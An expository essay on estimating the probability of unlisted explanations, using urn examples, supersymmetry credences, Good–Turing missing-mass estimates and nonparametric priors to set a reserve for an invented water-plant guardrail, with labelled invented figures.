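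The urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and there are 26 theories about what is in it, named A to Z. Someone chose which theory to make true by flipping a fair coin until it landed heads. Heads on the first flip meant Theory A, heads on the second meant Theory B, and so on, starting again if 26 flips produced no heads. So A has a prior of about 1/2, B about 1/4, and Z about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If Theory A is true, every ball is labelled "A" except one, which is labelled "Z". Theories B to Y work the same way with their own letters. If Theory Z is true, every ball is labelled "Z".

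You draw one ball at random, and it is a Z.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of drawing a Z | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| B to Y together | about 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Z | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The posterior of Theory A is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all the theories. The sum is almost exactly 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the posterior is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Theory Z is now almost certainly true. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Theory A's posterior, but their inputs give 3.3 × 10⁻⁸.)

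Suppose you had left out the three least probable theories, X, Y and Z, to keep the calculation short. Their priors add up to about one in ten million. Without them, the posterior of Theory A is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ divided by the sum of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for A and almost exactly the same amount for B to W together. That gives 0.5, the same as before the draw, even though the result had only one chance in 10¹⁵ of happening if A is true. This posterior is too high by a factor of about 15 million.

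Fitelson and Thomason also prove a reassuring theorem that helps explain the mistake. Let δ be the share of the probability of "A is false" that belongs to the theories you leave out. Then leaving them out changes the likelihood of the evidence, given that A is false, by less than δ. In the urn, that likelihood is really about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the shortened list gives 10⁻¹⁵. The difference is far less than one in a million, consistent with the theorem. But Bayes' theorem depends on the ratios of likelihoods, and the real likelihood is 30 million times the one from the shortened list.

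A stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem. If you leave out only theories with less than one chance in a billion, someone can add letters to the alphabet and balls to the urn until the last theory falls below your cutoff. Drawing a Z ball would then be even stronger evidence for that theory.

Their other example is about a theory that nobody has thought of. Suppose we are 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing. Then every photograph from space shows a shape with four corners joined by roughly straight edges. A tetrahedral Earth was so implausible that nobody had bothered to mention it, even to dismiss it. If we give the tetrahedron a prior of one in ten million, the sphere's probability falls to about one in a thousand. If we leave the tetrahedron out, the sphere's probability stays at about 99.999%.

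Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring very improbable theories is safe only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- At least one theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable.
- No theory outside the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable.

We can check the first condition by looking at the list. For theories nobody has conceived, the second condition means being certain that none of them would explain the evidence, and a failed search can't give us that certainty.

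The first condition needs some care, because a listed theory with a high likelihood gives little protection if its own prior is tiny. It is safer to look at L, the average likelihood over the list, with each hypothesis weighted by its share. No likelihood can be greater than one, so the updated probability of the catch-all can't be greater than

r / [r + (1 − r) × L]

With a reserve of 0.02 and an L of 0.5, this ceiling is about 0.04, so the catch-all's unknown likelihood hardly matters. As L falls towards r and below it, the ceiling rises quickly and the answer starts to depend heavily on the unknown likelihood.

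### A strange reading at the water plant

Suppose we vary the invented example so that a pressure sensor gives a strange reading just before the restart. The reading has a probability of 0.001 if the software has a memory leak, 0.002 if there is a network fault, and 0.01 if a bad update has corrupted the pump settings. The average, weighted by the current probabilities of these explanations (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01), is 0.00118. As in the urn example, every listed explanation makes the observation improbable.

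With a reserve of 0.02, the catch-all's updated probability is 0.02 times its likelihood, divided by the sum of that product and 0.98 × 0.00118.

| Likelihood of the reading under the catch-all (invented) | Updated probability of the catch-all |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

For a given prior on the catch-all and a given reading, the catch-all's probability can stay almost the same or rise to near certainty, depending on how probable the reading is under the catch-all. Nobody knows how to measure that likelihood. If the reading is about as improbable under the catch-all as under the listed hypotheses, it is almost no evidence about whether the list is complete.

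The reading also raises the estimate from the listed explanations. Corrupted settings make the reading ten times as probable as a memory leak does, so their share of the list rises from 1% to about 8%, and the average harm over the list rises from 0.00104 to about 0.0051. The guardrail would now narrowly block the restart even without a reserve. If the catch-all's updated probability is 0.95, the listed explanations have only 5% of the weight, and the overall estimate could be anywhere from about 0.0003 to about 0.95, depending on how harmful a restart would be if the cause is unlisted.

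A likelihood of 1 is hard to defend here. As with any hypothesis, the catch-all's probabilities for all possible sensor readings must add up to 1. If this reading has a likelihood of 1 under the catch-all, every other reading has a likelihood of 0, and nobody who doesn't know the cause could have predicted the reading so exactly. People can easily make this mistake after the event by treating whatever has just happened as what an unknown fault would do. Suppose instead that the engineers had sorted the possible readings into 50 kinds in advance and spread the catch-all's probability evenly over them. The likelihood would be 0.02, and the catch-all's updated probability would be about 0.26. An even spread is an assumption, and the answer depends on how finely the engineers divide the readings, but they would have to choose the categories before seeing the evidence. Some statistical priors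 supply such a likelihood automatically by specifying what a new category would look like.

A low likelihood under every listed hypothesis doesn't always suggest that the true one is missing. If a sensor reports pressure to six decimal places, every exact reading is very improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one. The reading counts against the listed hypotheses only if some other explanation would have made it much more probable.

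### Putting numbers on unknown physics

The philosopher Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells assigned definite numbers to unknown explanations in a real scientific dispute. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known elementary particle has a partner whose spin differs by one half. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find these partners, but it hasn't. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) asked how much confidence was reasonable, before and after that failure, in a version of the theory whose partners aren't enormously heavier than the known particles. Physicists who analyse data usually compare theories by ratios to avoid P(E). Dawid and Wells wanted to know how probable supersymmetry is, so they had to account for explanations nobody has thought of.

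They started with four basic hypotheses that cover every possibility: supersymmetry, grand unification (the idea that three of the forces of nature are one force at very high energies), both, or neither. For each of five striking observations, they then added the hypothesis that it has some other explanation. For example, calculations suggest that the strengths of the three forces become nearly equal at high energies. Supersymmetry and grand unification together predict this, but one of the added hypotheses is that an unknown theory explains it instead. Any combination of the five can be true alongside each basic hypothesis, which gives 4 × 2⁵ = 128 theories.

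This arrangement makes the likelihoods much easier to assign. The hypothesis that something unknown explains an observation has a likelihood of one for that observation by definition, and Dawid and Wells assumed that it leaves the likelihoods for the other observations unchanged. One of the five hypotheses is only a partial explanation, so they gave it a likelihood of 1/16. The uncertainty moves into the priors. For the three hypotheses that most clearly stand for unknown explanations, they used priors of 1.25% for an optimist about physicists' ability to find the right theories, 2.5% for a neutral observer, and 5% for a pessimist. They based the 2.5% on the guess that one in 40 theories that look as promising as supersymmetry will fit the data in its domain.

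Their results for supersymmetry were:

| Observer | Prior for an unknown explanation | Probability of supersymmetry before the LHC | After the LHC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 1.25% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral observer start with identical priors for supersymmetry and grand unification, so the 13-percentage-point gap between them before the LHC comes entirely from the added hypotheses. The pessimist's priors for the two known theories are half those of the other two, so not all of the pessimist's low figure comes from expecting unknown explanations. After the LHC, the gap between the optimist and the pessimist is 42 points, twice the largest change that the LHC's results caused in any of the three figures. This spread is too wide for Dawid and Wells to recommend particular values, and they say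 they aren't doing so.

Dawid and Wells did reach a conclusion that doesn't depend much on the exact values. Once a coincidence is much less probable than an unknown explanation, how much less makes almost no difference to the probability of the observation. They put the probability that the three forces would nearly meet by chance, with neither supersymmetry nor grand unification, at one in a thousand. Adding a 2.5% chance of an unknown explanation raises the probability of the observation to about 0.026. If the chance of coincidence had been one in a million, the figure would still be about 0.025. They think it seldom wise to put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1%, so they see little difference between a coincidence of one in 10⁴ and one in 10¹⁶.

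A harm estimator could use this method by asking how probable it was, before the strange reading, that some unlisted fault would produce a reading like it. That probability replaces separate estimates of the reserve and the likelihood, because only their product enters the calculation. For example, a reserve of 0.02 and a likelihood of 0.1 have a product of 0.002, so they give the same updated probability as a reserve of 0.002 and a likelihood of 1.

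But the method penalizes unknown theories that explain several things at once. Dawid and Wells multiply the priors of their added hypotheses, so for the neutral observer an unknown explanation of two observations has a prior of 2.5% × 2.5%, or about one in 1,600. Grand unification explains a good deal of both the forces' near meeting and the pattern of the known particles, but it has a single prior of 5%. In the water plant, one hidden fault could cause three strange readings. If the estimator gave each reading an independent 2% chance of an unlisted cause, it would put the chance of unlisted causes for all three at eight in a million, even though the probability of a single fault causing them all might have been close to 2%.

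## Estimating the reserve from how often new kinds of event turn up

Dawid and Wells had to guess how often an unknown theory turns out to be right. People who run a plant may instead be able to count, from their incident reports, how often something has gone wrong in a way that was new to the plant. That rate is a natural first figure for the reserve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the water plant has 400 past incident reports, which its engineers have sorted by cause into 60 kinds. Eight of those kinds occur only once. Statisticians use the term *missing mass* for the total probability of the kinds not yet in the file. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of reports. Here that is 8/400 = 0.02, the reserve used for the plant so far.

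### Why one-off kinds predict new ones

Eight of the 400 reports are the only ones of their kind, so each would have been a new kind to someone who had read the other 399. The next report to arrive has roughly the same chance of being a new kind as one taken at random from the file, which is about 8 in 400. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) mention this leave-one-out reading, alongside a short derivation, in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*.

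Write pᵢ for the probability that a report is of kind i, and n for the number of reports. Kind i is absent from all n reports with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average missing mass is

sum over all i of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Kind i appears exactly once with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n reports could be the one. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of one-off kinds. Dividing by n gives

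sum over all i of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average the estimate is exactly right for a file with one fewer report and slightly too high for the file we have. In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire show that the average excess is at most 1/n, or 0.0025 for 400 reports.

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of the key was a three-letter sequence that the operator picked from a book, and operators tended to pick entries already used, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the current entry had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 but later forgot the details of Turing's simple argument for it.

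The total of 60 kinds plays no part in the calculation. If the same file had no one-off kinds, the estimate would be zero, and using it as the reserve would break Cromwell's rule. (Bayesian priors for new categories give a similar estimate that stays above zero.)

### How far off 0.02 could be

McAllester and Schapire proved a limit on the error that holds whatever the true probabilities are. With probability at least 1 − δ,

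missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(3/δ) is about 4.09. The constant 2√2 + √3 is about 4.56. With 400 reports the margin is 0.46, which is 23 times the estimate, so we can conclude only that the missing mass is probably below 0.48. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 213,000 reports. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives a tighter bound with a margin of (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n), or 0.25 for 400 reports.

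These margins are wide because they cover every possible distribution. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare them with intervals based on large-sample approximations. One treats the number of one-off kinds as a Poisson count, the usual model for counts of rare events. Another uses the normal distribution and the number of kinds seen exactly twice, which we can suppose is six.

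| Method | 95% range for the missing mass (invented data) |
| --- | --- |
| McAllester and Schapire | 0 to 0.48 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 0 to 0.27 |
| Poisson interval | 0.009 to 0.039 |
| Normal interval | 0 to 0.042 |

Chang and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated samples for each of many settings. The guaranteed bounds they tested contained the true value nearly every time, but they were much wider than necessary, and some ran from 0 to 1 even for fairly large samples. A rule that switched between the Poisson and normal intervals did well in most settings. Under that rule, we would use the normal interval for our figures.

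Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out the typical size of the error. In large samples, the average squared error is about

(1/n) × [2 × (kinds seen twice)/n + (kinds seen once)/n × (1 − (kinds seen once)/n)]

With six kinds of event seen twice and eight seen once, the square root of this is 0.011. Under the least favourable distribution it would be about 0.039, and no estimator has a worst case below about 0.025. An operator who wants a cautious reserve would do better to use 0.04, which is near the top of the approximate intervals, than 0.48, which is high mostly because so little can be proved without assumptions.

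### No formula works for every distribution

The margins above are absolute errors, and they shrink to zero as the file grows. But the missing mass usually shrinks too, so the relative error is what matters here. If the missing mass is 0.04 and the estimate is 0.02, the absolute error is small, yet the reserve adds only half as much harm to the guardrail's estimate as it should. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator's relative error is guaranteed to shrink to zero for every distribution.

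The proof builds two distributions that can produce exactly the same data. Both start from a ranked list of kinds, each half as probable as the one before. Every kind after the first then splits into a pair that shares its probability in a ratio of 1:3 or 3:1. The two distributions split one pair in opposite ways. Both can produce a sample that contains one member of that pair but not the other, and nothing rarer. The missing mass is then 40% larger under one distribution than under the other. Because the data are identical, an estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

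The theorem proves only a very small failure. At infinitely many sample sizes, the estimate has a more than one in 10,000 chance of being off by more than one part in 10,000. Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to sharpen these figures. The result rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that estimates will usually be far off.

The trouble comes from distributions with light tails, in which the probabilities of successive kinds fall off very quickly. However many reports come in, only a handful of kinds will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate always rests on a small count. A heavy tail contains many rare kinds, so new ones keep turning up. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, gave a simpler proof of the impossibility and showed that for heavy tails of a standard form, Good–Turing improves about as fast as any estimator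 can. That may still be slow. If the probability of the j-th most common kind falls as 1/j², halving the relative error takes 16 times as many reports. The engineers can't tell with much confidence from a file of 60 kinds which sort of tail their plant has.

Better formulas reduce the error only slightly. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, showed that Good–Turing is the first term of a longer sum that also uses the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on. The full sum has almost no bias, but it varies too much from sample to sample to be useful. They used a genetic algorithm to search for a compromise between bias and variation. When there were at least as many observations as kinds, the result was more accurate than Good–Turing in over 96% of runs, with about 80% of its mean squared error. That would cut a typical error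 of 0.011 to about 0.010.

Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, address the larger problem of estimating the probability of every kind. They treat the unknown probabilities as draws from a prior, find the prior that best fits the counts, and use it to adjust each count. They measure error against an ideal estimator that knows the list of probabilities but not which probability belongs to which kind. Quadrupling the data cuts the new method's worst-case excess error by about 60%, compared with about half at most for a standard form of Good–Turing (ignoring logarithmic factors). The new method also consistently performed better on English text and US Census data. But it starts from a fixed number of possible kinds, including those with a count of zero. The Census Bureau's list of surnames can supply that number, but there is no such list for faults that no engineer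 has thought of.

### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers use this estimate for a purpose close to ours. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where each input is a sighting and its path through the code is the species. The share of inputs whose path came up only once estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If every undiscovered bug lies on an undiscovered path, the chance that the next input exposes a new bug can't be higher than the chance that it takes a new path. Böhme calls the chance of having missed something the *residual risk*.

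In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme suggests that security assessors report this number and that certification companies set thresholds for it, much like a guardrail's threshold for harm. The assurance covers only attackers with no more resources and no better a fuzzer than the assessor has.

Fuzzing avoids the sample-size problem. McAllester and Schapire's margin falls to about 0.003 after ten million inputs, whereas no plant will ever have ten million incidents. But the usual methods assume that the chance of reaching each path stays much the same throughout testing. Many fuzzers change those chances as they run, because they keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variants of them. *STADS* set out to measure and correct the resulting bias. Testers also use related estimators to judge how much of a program their inputs could ever reach. *Assessing Reliability of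 Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check these estimators, which is difficult because no analysis of a real program can establish the right answer.

### A new kind of incident is not a missing explanation

The Good–Turing estimate of 0.02 is the probability that the next report, whatever it concerns, is of a kind not among the 60 already on file. The reserve should instead be the probability that the cause of today's slow software is missing from a list of three. If the harm estimator lists only three of the 60 known kinds, the catch-all must also cover the other 57, and the Good–Turing estimate doesn't include their probability.

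Today's incident is also not a random draw from the file. Suppose that 25 of the 400 reports concern slow software and two of those describe one-off causes. The estimate for slow software is then 2/25 = 0.08, four times the figure for the whole file, with a Poisson interval from about 0.01 to 0.29. This estimate is more relevant to today's incident but much less precise, because it rests on fewer reports.

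Misfiled reports can hide new kinds of event. An engineer who restarts slow software and sees it recover may write "memory leak" without finding the cause. If the true cause was new, the count of kinds seen only once is one too low, and so the estimate of the reserve is too low.

The method is more relevant to missing explanations when a harm estimator applies it to its own search for theories. Suppose the system draws theories at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The share of draws whose theory came up only once then estimates the total probability of the theories it hasn't drawn. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, works out how to improve this estimate when the system can also calculate prior times likelihood for each theory it draws, as a Bayesian system usually can. The approach gives no useful estimate until some theory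 has come up twice. An operator could use it to detect that the search has covered too little of the prior, but not that the prior leaves out the true theory.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, make a related point about AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them, and retrain on those that pass. Good–Turing can estimate how much of the model's current range is missing from one batch of output. It doesn't estimate the chance of a discovery that is both correct and new, because an output missing from that batch may be wrong or may have appeared in an earlier one. In their mathematical model of retraining, outputs that consistently score higher than others gain an exponentially growing advantage, and the system can settle permanently on its early finds. Tying each update to a fixed starting distribution prevents this.

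If an engineer keeps asking a language model for possible causes, the estimated reserve will fall towards zero as the answers start to repeat, even if none of them is the true cause.

### Drift, clusters and attackers

The leave-one-out argument works if the reports are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The error bounds need the stronger assumption that the reports are independent draws from fixed probabilities. Conformal methods, which can test whether a case belongs to a new class, also rely on exchangeability.

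But plants change. Suppose six of the eight one-off kinds appeared in the last 50 reports, after the operator installed new control software. Then 6/50 = 0.12 is a better estimate for the near future than 0.02, and the engineers would see this only if they looked at the dates.

Clusters cause a less obvious error. If one storm produces five reports of the same new fault, that fault counts as a kind seen five times, so the estimate leaves it out. Chang and colleagues may have seen a similar effect with tweets by Ariana Grande and Jimmy Fallon. They split each person's tweets at random, calculated intervals from one half and tested them on the other. Most of the intervals contained the observed values, but the second half had more new words than the missing-mass interval allowed. They suggest that some topics surge briefly and appear in a single tweet, though the normal approximation may also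 be a cause. A plant can reduce the problem by counting each storm as one report.

The reserve is harder to estimate when there is an attacker, because anyone who has read the incident file can choose a kind of event that isn't in it. The chance of a new kind then depends on the attacker's skill and aims, and the 400 reports contain almost no information about either.

### Who decides what counts as a kind

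Even with correct arithmetic, the estimate depends on how the engineers sort the 400 reports. If they put every sensor problem under "sensor fault" and group pump and software problems just as broadly, there might be no one-off kinds left, and the estimate would be zero. If they record the exact model, time and weather for each incident, all 400 could be one of a kind, and the estimate would be 1.

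For a harm estimate, two incidents can reasonably count as the same kind if one explicit hypothesis would cover both and a restart would be about equally dangerous in each. This still leaves room for judgment, so the engineers should fix the categories before they count. Having two people sort the reports separately would also help. If one person's sorting gives an estimate of 0.01 and the other's gives 0.05, the disagreement matters more than the sampling error.

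### Rare kinds that carry most of the harm

Good–Turing estimates how probable the unseen kinds of event are, but not how harmful they are. Bubeck and colleagues faced this problem with power grids. Operators may have only minutes to simulate more than 100,000 possible failures, and the few that could bring down the grid are very rare. Bubeck and colleagues therefore adapted the estimate to count only the dangerous failures that have appeared exactly once.

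If one of the plant's eight one-off kinds of incident led to badly treated water, the estimated chance that the next incident is both new and harmful is 1/400 = 0.0025. This estimates the product of the reserve and the chance of harm if the cause is unlisted, which are both difficult to estimate separately. But it is based on the harm past incidents did, and a restart might not do the same harm. The estimate also rests on a single report, so its Poisson interval is wide, running from about 0.0001 to 0.014, and includes the guardrail's threshold of 0.005. Even if none of the eight had been harmful, the interval would reach 0.009. The plant would need about 740 reports without a harmful one-off kind to bring the upper end below the threshold.

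Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same limitation in safety tests of AI models. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result, one with no harmful answers, favours a lower rate of harmful answers over one twice as high, without using Good–Turing. A clean result on 520 test prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result less than doubles the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

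For a fixed set of prompts, Kaur proposes more sensitive detection. A stricter judge that also flags borderline answers makes the counted event more common, so its absence is more informative. Plant staff can do much the same by recording near misses, such as a pump that began to overdose a chemical before an operator stopped it.

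## Priors that keep probability for new explanations

The Good–Turing estimate would give the water plant a reserve of zero if no kind of incident appeared exactly once in its file. Bayesian statisticians avoid this by choosing a prior under which the next item always has some chance of being a new kind. They call such priors *nonparametric* because the number of kinds can grow with the data. With one more component, these priors also describe what a new kind would look like, which gives the new kind a likelihood.

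### The seating rule

The simplest nonparametric prior is the *Dirichlet process*, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973. Mathematicians often explain it with a restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time, and the first sits at an empty table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people at it, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a fixed number θ, the *concentration*. Once n customers have sat down, the next one starts a new table with probability

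θ / (θ + n)

For the plant, the customers are incident reports and the tables are kinds of incident. With θ = 20, the chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident is one half after 20 reports and 0.048 after 400, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero.

Jim Pitman and Marc Yor studied a more flexible version in 1997. The *Pitman–Yor process* has a second number σ, the *discount*, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Every occupied table loses σ from its weight, and the empty table gains what they lose. With k tables occupied, the next customer starts a new one with probability

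(θ + σk) / (θ + n)

If σ is zero, this prior is a Dirichlet process, and for a given θ, two equally long files get the same reserve even if one has 60 kinds and the other has 10. If σ is positive, each discovery makes further discoveries more probable than they would otherwise have been, so the file with 60 kinds gets a larger reserve. De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, consider the Dirichlet process too restrictive because its reserve doesn't depend on the number of kinds so far, which shows how varied the data are.

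### Probabilities for kinds that nobody has named

It may seem odd to give any probability to a kind of event that nobody has thought of. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) gives the example of a traveller who surveys the animals in a new region, expects black crows, and comes across a giant panda. The traveller had no earlier belief about pandas to update.

Zabell's answer is to assign probabilities to patterns of repeats rather than to particular animals. With five incident reports, for example, one possible pattern is that the first and fourth are of the same kind and each of the other three is the only report of its kind. An engineer can judge how probable that pattern is without naming any of the kinds. The main assumption is a symmetry between patterns with the same group sizes, which are equally probable whichever reports are in the groups. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman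 proved in 1978 that anyone who accepts this symmetry is reasoning as if they had a prior over how common the most common kind is, how common the second most common is, and so on, with some probability possibly left for kinds that only ever occur once.

Kingman also found a natural prior of this kind. He started with a fixed number of possible kinds, gave each the same prior weight, and let the number grow without limit while the weight shrank. If the product of the number and the weight approaches θ, the result is the seating rule of the Dirichlet process. When θ = 1 and no kinds are known at the start, this is a rule that the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 without a clear justification.

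Stronger assumptions single out each of the two processes. *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations* (Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues, 2017) reviews these results for models with an unlimited number of kinds. Both results assume that the probability of seeing a known kind again depends only on how often it has occurred and on the length of the file. If the probability of a new kind depends only on the length of the file, the prior must be a Dirichlet process, as Eugenio Regazzini and later Albert Lo showed. If it also depends on the number of kinds so far, the prior must be a Pitman–Yor process, as Zabell showed in 1997.

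Neither rule uses the number of one-off kinds, whereas Good–Turing uses only that number and the length of the file. Once θ and σ are fixed, the plant's reserve is the same whether 8 or 40 of its 60 kinds are one-offs. The number of one-offs can affect the reserve only by influencing the choice of θ and σ.

### Six priors for one incident file

The plant's hypothetical file has 400 reports of 60 kinds, eight of which appear only once. We can use a sampling formula from *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of coverage probabilities and distinct counts from sketched data* (Favaro and Sesia, 2022) to calculate how many kinds to expect in 400 reports under each prior, and how many of those kinds should appear only once.

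| Prior | Expected kinds | Expected one-off kinds | Reserve after the 400 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet, θ = 1 (De Morgan's rule) | 7 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Dirichlet, θ = 8.1 | 32 | 8 | 0.020 |
| Dirichlet, θ = 20 | 61 | 19 | 0.048 |
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 0, σ = 8/60 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 43 | 23 | 0.077 |
| Laplace's rule, exactly 70 kinds | 60 | 9 | 0.021 |
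| *The plant's file (invented)* | *60* | *8* | |

All six reserves come from the same reports, but the largest is about 30 times the smallest. The guardrail would allow the restart with a reserve of 0.0025 even if an unlisted cause made harm certain, but with a reserve of 0.077 it would block the restart if an unlisted cause made harm only slightly more probable than corrupted settings do.

No Dirichlet process fits this file well. With θ = 20, the number of kinds is about right, but less than 1% of files would have eight or fewer one-off kinds. With θ = 8.1, the number of one-off kinds is right, but the total number of kinds is about half the actual figure. A positive σ makes the mismatch worse because it adds rare kinds.

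Laplace's rule, the oldest in the table, fits best. It assumes a known number of possible kinds, t, and gives a kind seen m times in n reports the probability (m + 1)/(n + t). With t = 70, each of the ten unseen kinds has a probability of 1/470, for a total of 0.021. But once the plant has seen all 70 kinds, the rule reserves no probability for new ones, which is the problem nonparametric priors are supposed to solve. A partial remedy is to treat the total number of kinds as unknown and give it a prior. Colombi, Argiento and colleagues (2025) do this in *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas*, in a study of ants in two parks in Trieste, where the number of species is uncertain but finite. They say the choice between a finite and an unlimited number should depend on which is more realistic for the application. I think an unlimited number is more realistic for a plant whose suppliers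 keep changing the software, even though a limit of 70 fits the old reports better.

The prior also determines how quickly the reserve falls. Suppose the plant collects another 400 reports. Under the Dirichlet process with θ = 20, we would expect about 13 new kinds, and the reserve would halve to 0.024. Under the Pitman–Yor process with σ = 0.5, we would expect about 26 new kinds, and the reserve would fall only from 0.077 to about 0.055. In general, if n is the number of reports, the number of kinds grows as log n in a Dirichlet process and as n^σ in a Pitman–Yor process with positive σ.

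### The link with Good–Turing

The Pitman–Yor process with θ = 0 and σ = 8/60 gives the Good–Turing figure of 0.020 by construction, because σ is set to the share of kinds seen exactly once, 8 out of 60. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, show that in data from a Pitman–Yor process with σ between 0 and 1, this share approaches σ as the sample grows. The influence of θ also fades, so the reserve (θ + σk)/(θ + n) approaches σk/n, which approaches the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by n.

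The theorem applies to large samples from a process of the assumed type, and the plant's file doesn't look like such a sample. With θ = 0 and σ = 8/60, we would expect two or three kinds in 400 reports, but the file has 60. The matching figure of 0.020 therefore doesn't independently support Good–Turing.

At this sample size θ still matters a good deal. With σ held at 8/60, raising θ from 0 to 20 lifts the reserve from 0.020 to 0.067. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, prove that σ can be learned from enough data if the Pitman–Yor model is correct, but that θ cannot be learned from any amount. A Bayesian's conclusions about θ therefore depend on the prior on θ however much data there is, and Balocchi and colleagues advise caution for this reason. An operator who uses a Pitman–Yor reserve should at least report it for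 several values of θ.

All these figures share the limits of Good–Turing, including that they describe the next report and not today's list of three causes.

### What a new explanation would look like

A *mixture model* also describes what incidents of each kind look like. Each kind has its own settings, such as the typical pressure reading when that fault is present. When a new kind appears, the model draws that kind's settings at random from a *base distribution*, which covers the range of settings a kind could have.

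The base distribution supplies the unstated theories and their shares of the catch-all's probability, so the model can calculate the likelihood that Salmon called intractable. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025), the weight of a known kind is the number of past cases of that kind times the probability of the new observation given those cases. The weight of a new kind is the concentration parameter times the average probability of the observation over the base distribution. Dividing each weight by the total gives the updated probabilities.

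We can now assign a likelihood to the strange reading in the invented water plant example. Suppose the sensor showed a pressure 3 bar above normal, to the nearest 0.1 bar, and that a new kind of fault shifts the pressure by an amount drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. As before, the reserve is 0.02 and the average likelihood over the listed causes is 0.00118.

| Spread (standard deviation) of the base distribution (invented) | Likelihood of the reading under a new kind | Updated probability of a new kind |
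| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bar | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 2 bar | 0.0065 | 0.10 |
| 20 bar | 0.0020 | 0.03 |

With a spread of 1 bar, a shift of 3 bar is improbable for a new fault too, and the reading lowers the probability that the cause is new. A spread of 20 bar covers almost any reading but gives little probability to each one. A very broad base distribution can therefore make new explanations harder to detect, so it is not automatically the cautious choice.

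The base distribution can supply a harm probability in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one new fault in ten makes a restart as dangerous as corrupted settings do (0.05) and the other nine make it as safe as a memory leak does (0.0001). The average is h = 0.0051. Before the strange reading, a reserve of 0.02 would raise the estimated harm only from 0.00104 to 0.00112. Even if every new fault were as dangerous as corrupted settings, the estimate would be about 0.002, well below the threshold of 0.005. That reassurance depends entirely on the modeller's assumption that no new fault could be worse than corrupted settings.

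### Detecting unfamiliar images

Linderman and colleagues use this method for *out-of-distribution detection*, recognizing inputs unlike anything in a system's training data. A trained neural network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers. The mixture model treats each known class of image as a cluster of such lists and calculates the probability that a new image belongs to a class not yet seen. A popular method instead compares an image's distance from each known class with its distance from the data as a whole. Linderman and colleagues show that this comparison closely approximates the mixture model's calculation when all the classes have the same spread.

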